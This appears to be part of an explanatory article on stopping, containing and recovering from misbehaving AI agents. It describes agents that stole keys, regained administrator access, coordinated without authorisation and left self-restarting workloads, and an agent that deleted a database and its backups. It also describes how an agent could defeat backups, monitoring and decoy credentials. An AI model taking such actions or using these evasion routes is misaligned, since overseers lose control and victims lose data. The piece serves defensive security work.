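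### Thirty minutes to rule out a problem

OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they receive an urgent alert about it and can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that seems to have applied on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody had established a need to stop it.

For example, suppose pausing a test costs $20,000 in lost computing time and letting a real compromise continue costs $2 million. Pausing is cheaper on average whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 20,000 / 2,000,000, or 1%. Few people can be 99% sure after half an hour that an alert is false. The case for pausing is stronger if the operator saves each job's progress, because a false alarm then only delays the work.

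The rule would probably have stopped the test on 27 June, because the responders had confirmed that the scanning was real. They could still have called the alert false on the grounds that the test was meant to involve hacking. To prevent this, OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.

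On 19 July, a pause half an hour after the alert would have come more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. But responders first have to identify the right job to pause. Until then, a sensible default would be to pause everything that uses the affected system, in this case everything connected to the package store.

OpenAI describes the deadline as applying to alerts from its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions. It says this monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from a conventional security tool, so the deadline should cover that tool's alerts too. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting a problem, so a pause could come up to an hour after the problem is spotted. It is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

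Frequent false alarms could undermine the rule, because staff who have to pause important work every night may start declaring alerts false too quickly, much as Claude Code's users stopped reading permission prompts. An operator can watch for this by checking a sample of dismissed alerts.

### Ways to cut an agent off

Once somebody decides to act, there are several ways to stop an agent, and each leaves something behind.

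| Action | What it stops | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke tokens | Any use of those tokens, from anywhere | Tokens nobody knows about, and new ones made with a stolen signing key |
| Halt every job of one type | All the agents in those jobs, including ones nobody suspects | Jobs missing from the records, and programs the agents left elsewhere |
| Cut off part of the network | Traffic in and out, whichever job or credential is involved | Movement inside that part, and stolen credentials used from elsewhere |
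| Rebuild machines | Hidden programs and altered settings on them | Stolen credentials, and accounts on other systems |

Revoking tokens causes the least disruption if the operator knows which ones the agent has, including any it obtained for itself. On 9 July, for example, OpenAI's agents got one-year tokens for the package store.

An operator can halt every job of one type without working out which agents misbehaved. OpenAI is building a tool that can stop jobs across the company by type of workload, type of agent or task. The operator also has to block new jobs, because an automatic scheduler could otherwise start replacements. OpenAI did this for its hacking test by 20 July. However, a halt command can only stop jobs that the operator has a record of, and finding every copy of the models took longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all the workloads using that family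 of research models, then found another, little-used version still running on 29 July.

An agent can also continue because the order to stop never reached it. Jarmak describes a safeguard that doesn't depend on reaching the agent. Each assignment has a number, and the system that the agent wants to change accepts only requests with the current number. When the operator reassigns the work, the number goes up, and the system refuses further requests from the old agent even if that agent is still running.

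Cutting off part of the network is often the best first step, because it works before anyone knows which jobs or credentials are involved. It would not have stopped the July agents from using stolen credentials at their outside base. It also interrupts everyone else's work, so operators may hesitate to use it unless they have agreed in advance who can order it.

Rebuilding should normally come after the other steps, since an intruder with a working credential could get straight back into a clean machine. According to Hatagale, the agents had set up a group of self-restarting workloads across eleven machines at Hugging Face, so deleting the workloads alone would not have removed them. Investigators will also want a copy of a machine's contents before anyone erases it. OpenAI preserved the package store's storage when it took the store offline on 5 July.

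In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI shut down six workloads that agents had created, disabled the 311 message repositories and removed the 22 administrator accounts. Stopping the agents isn't enough. The administrator account in the last row of the timeline still existed more than seven hours after OpenAI began stopping the tests, and anyone with its password could presumably have used it.

Agents regained administrator access on 19 July with a signing key they had stolen on 13 July, a week after OpenAI cleaned up the first compromise. The clean-up could not have removed the key, so the dates don't quite support Horatau's criticism that OpenAI left it behind. OpenAI missed the key because it hadn't noticed the second compromise, and a more thorough clean-up in early July would not have changed that.

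OpenAI has also become slower to restart workloads. It now decides on each one separately and sets conditions on the network, the instructions and the monitoring. It did not automatically allow even lower-risk hacking tests to resume.

### Undoing the damage

Stopping an agent doesn't restore what it deleted or changed. The operator needs copies the agent couldn't reach to do that, and Jarmak recommends putting the means of recovery outside the area that a single failure can affect. At PocketOS, a single request from the agent deleted both the database and the backups the customer could see.

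No credential that an agent holds or could find should allow it to delete a backup or shorten the time the system keeps one. An agent that cut this time from 30 days to one could then wait for the backups to expire. An agent may need permission to create backups, but even that can be dangerous. If the system keeps only the latest ten copies, an agent can push out the good ones by making ten bad ones, so it is safer to keep copies by age. The operator should protect the decryption keys in the same way, since an encrypted backup is useless without them.

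How long to keep backups depends on how long the company takes to notice a problem. People usually notice a missing database within minutes, but they may take weeks to notice that an agent has altered some records. If a company keeps daily backups for seven days and takes 11.5 days to notice, as OpenAI did in July, every backup it still has will contain the altered records. Keeping one copy a month for a year would add little cost and limit the loss to at most about a month's changes.

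Jarmak warns that a recovery procedure may pass its test even though it relies on credentials whose compromise would also destroy the means of recovery. A drill should therefore assume that the intruder has every credential the agent could reach, and require staff to restore the data without them. After restoring a system, staff need to replace its credentials again, because an old copy may bring back a stolen key or an account the agent created.

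Reversible actions, such as Railway's delayed deletions, reduce the need for backups. A file store can also keep earlier versions of each file. Claude Cowork has a setting that forbids deletion, but an agent can still empty a file, so the setting protects the contents only if something else keeps earlier versions. Permanent erasure should require a separate permission that agents don't normally have.

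Stopping an agent halfway through a task creates a smaller problem. If the agent has sent a payment but not yet recorded the result, its replacement may send the payment again. Jarmak's remedy is to record the intended action under a unique identifier before carrying it out. The replacement retries with the same identifier, and the payment system returns the earlier result instead of paying twice. This works only if the outside system supports such identifiers.

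None of this helps with stolen information, because nobody can recall a copy that has left the company. Backups would have done little for Hugging Face, where the agents mainly read and copied data. To limit the damage from theft, a company has to notice it quickly and replace any credentials the thief could use.

### Isolation that hides the agent

Strong isolation can make a compromise harder to notice. Many companies run endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. When Anthropic put Claude Cowork in a virtual machine, customers' security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor the agent's activity. It could detect that a virtual machine was running but couldn't inspect the programs inside it.

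Anthropic's partial remedy is to let administrators retrieve logs of the agent's activity afterwards, which it acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring. The logs can help reconstruct an incident, but they do little to help anyone notice it sooner. They may not reveal every theft either. Anthropic warns in the same account that when hidden instructions lead an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

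The isolation may still be worth the loss of visibility. Suppose a virtual machine cuts the damage an agent can do per hour to a tenth, but the company takes three times as long to notice. The total damage falls to three-tenths of what it would have been. That calculation fails if the agent escapes the virtual machine, because it can then do the full hourly damage, and the company may have missed the early signs.

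An operator can recover some visibility by putting monitoring software inside the virtual machine, although an agent that gains administrator rights there could turn it off or feed it false information. Monitoring outside the virtual machine is harder for the agent to interfere with. The host can record which shared files change, and a proxy can record where the agent connects, but these records don't show every program the agent runs. Both can send their records immediately to a system the agent can't alter.

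OpenAI is adding more sensors on its host machines, along with tripwires that rely on deception. A decoy credential is a common example. The operator leaves a key where an agent is unlikely to find it without snooping, gives it no useful permissions and sets an alarm for any attempt to use it. The alarm goes off at the service that receives the key, so it works even if the operator can't see inside the virtual machine. An agent that suspects a trap may leave the key alone, and one that finds it by accident may set off a false alarm, but the decoy takes almost no effort to maintain.
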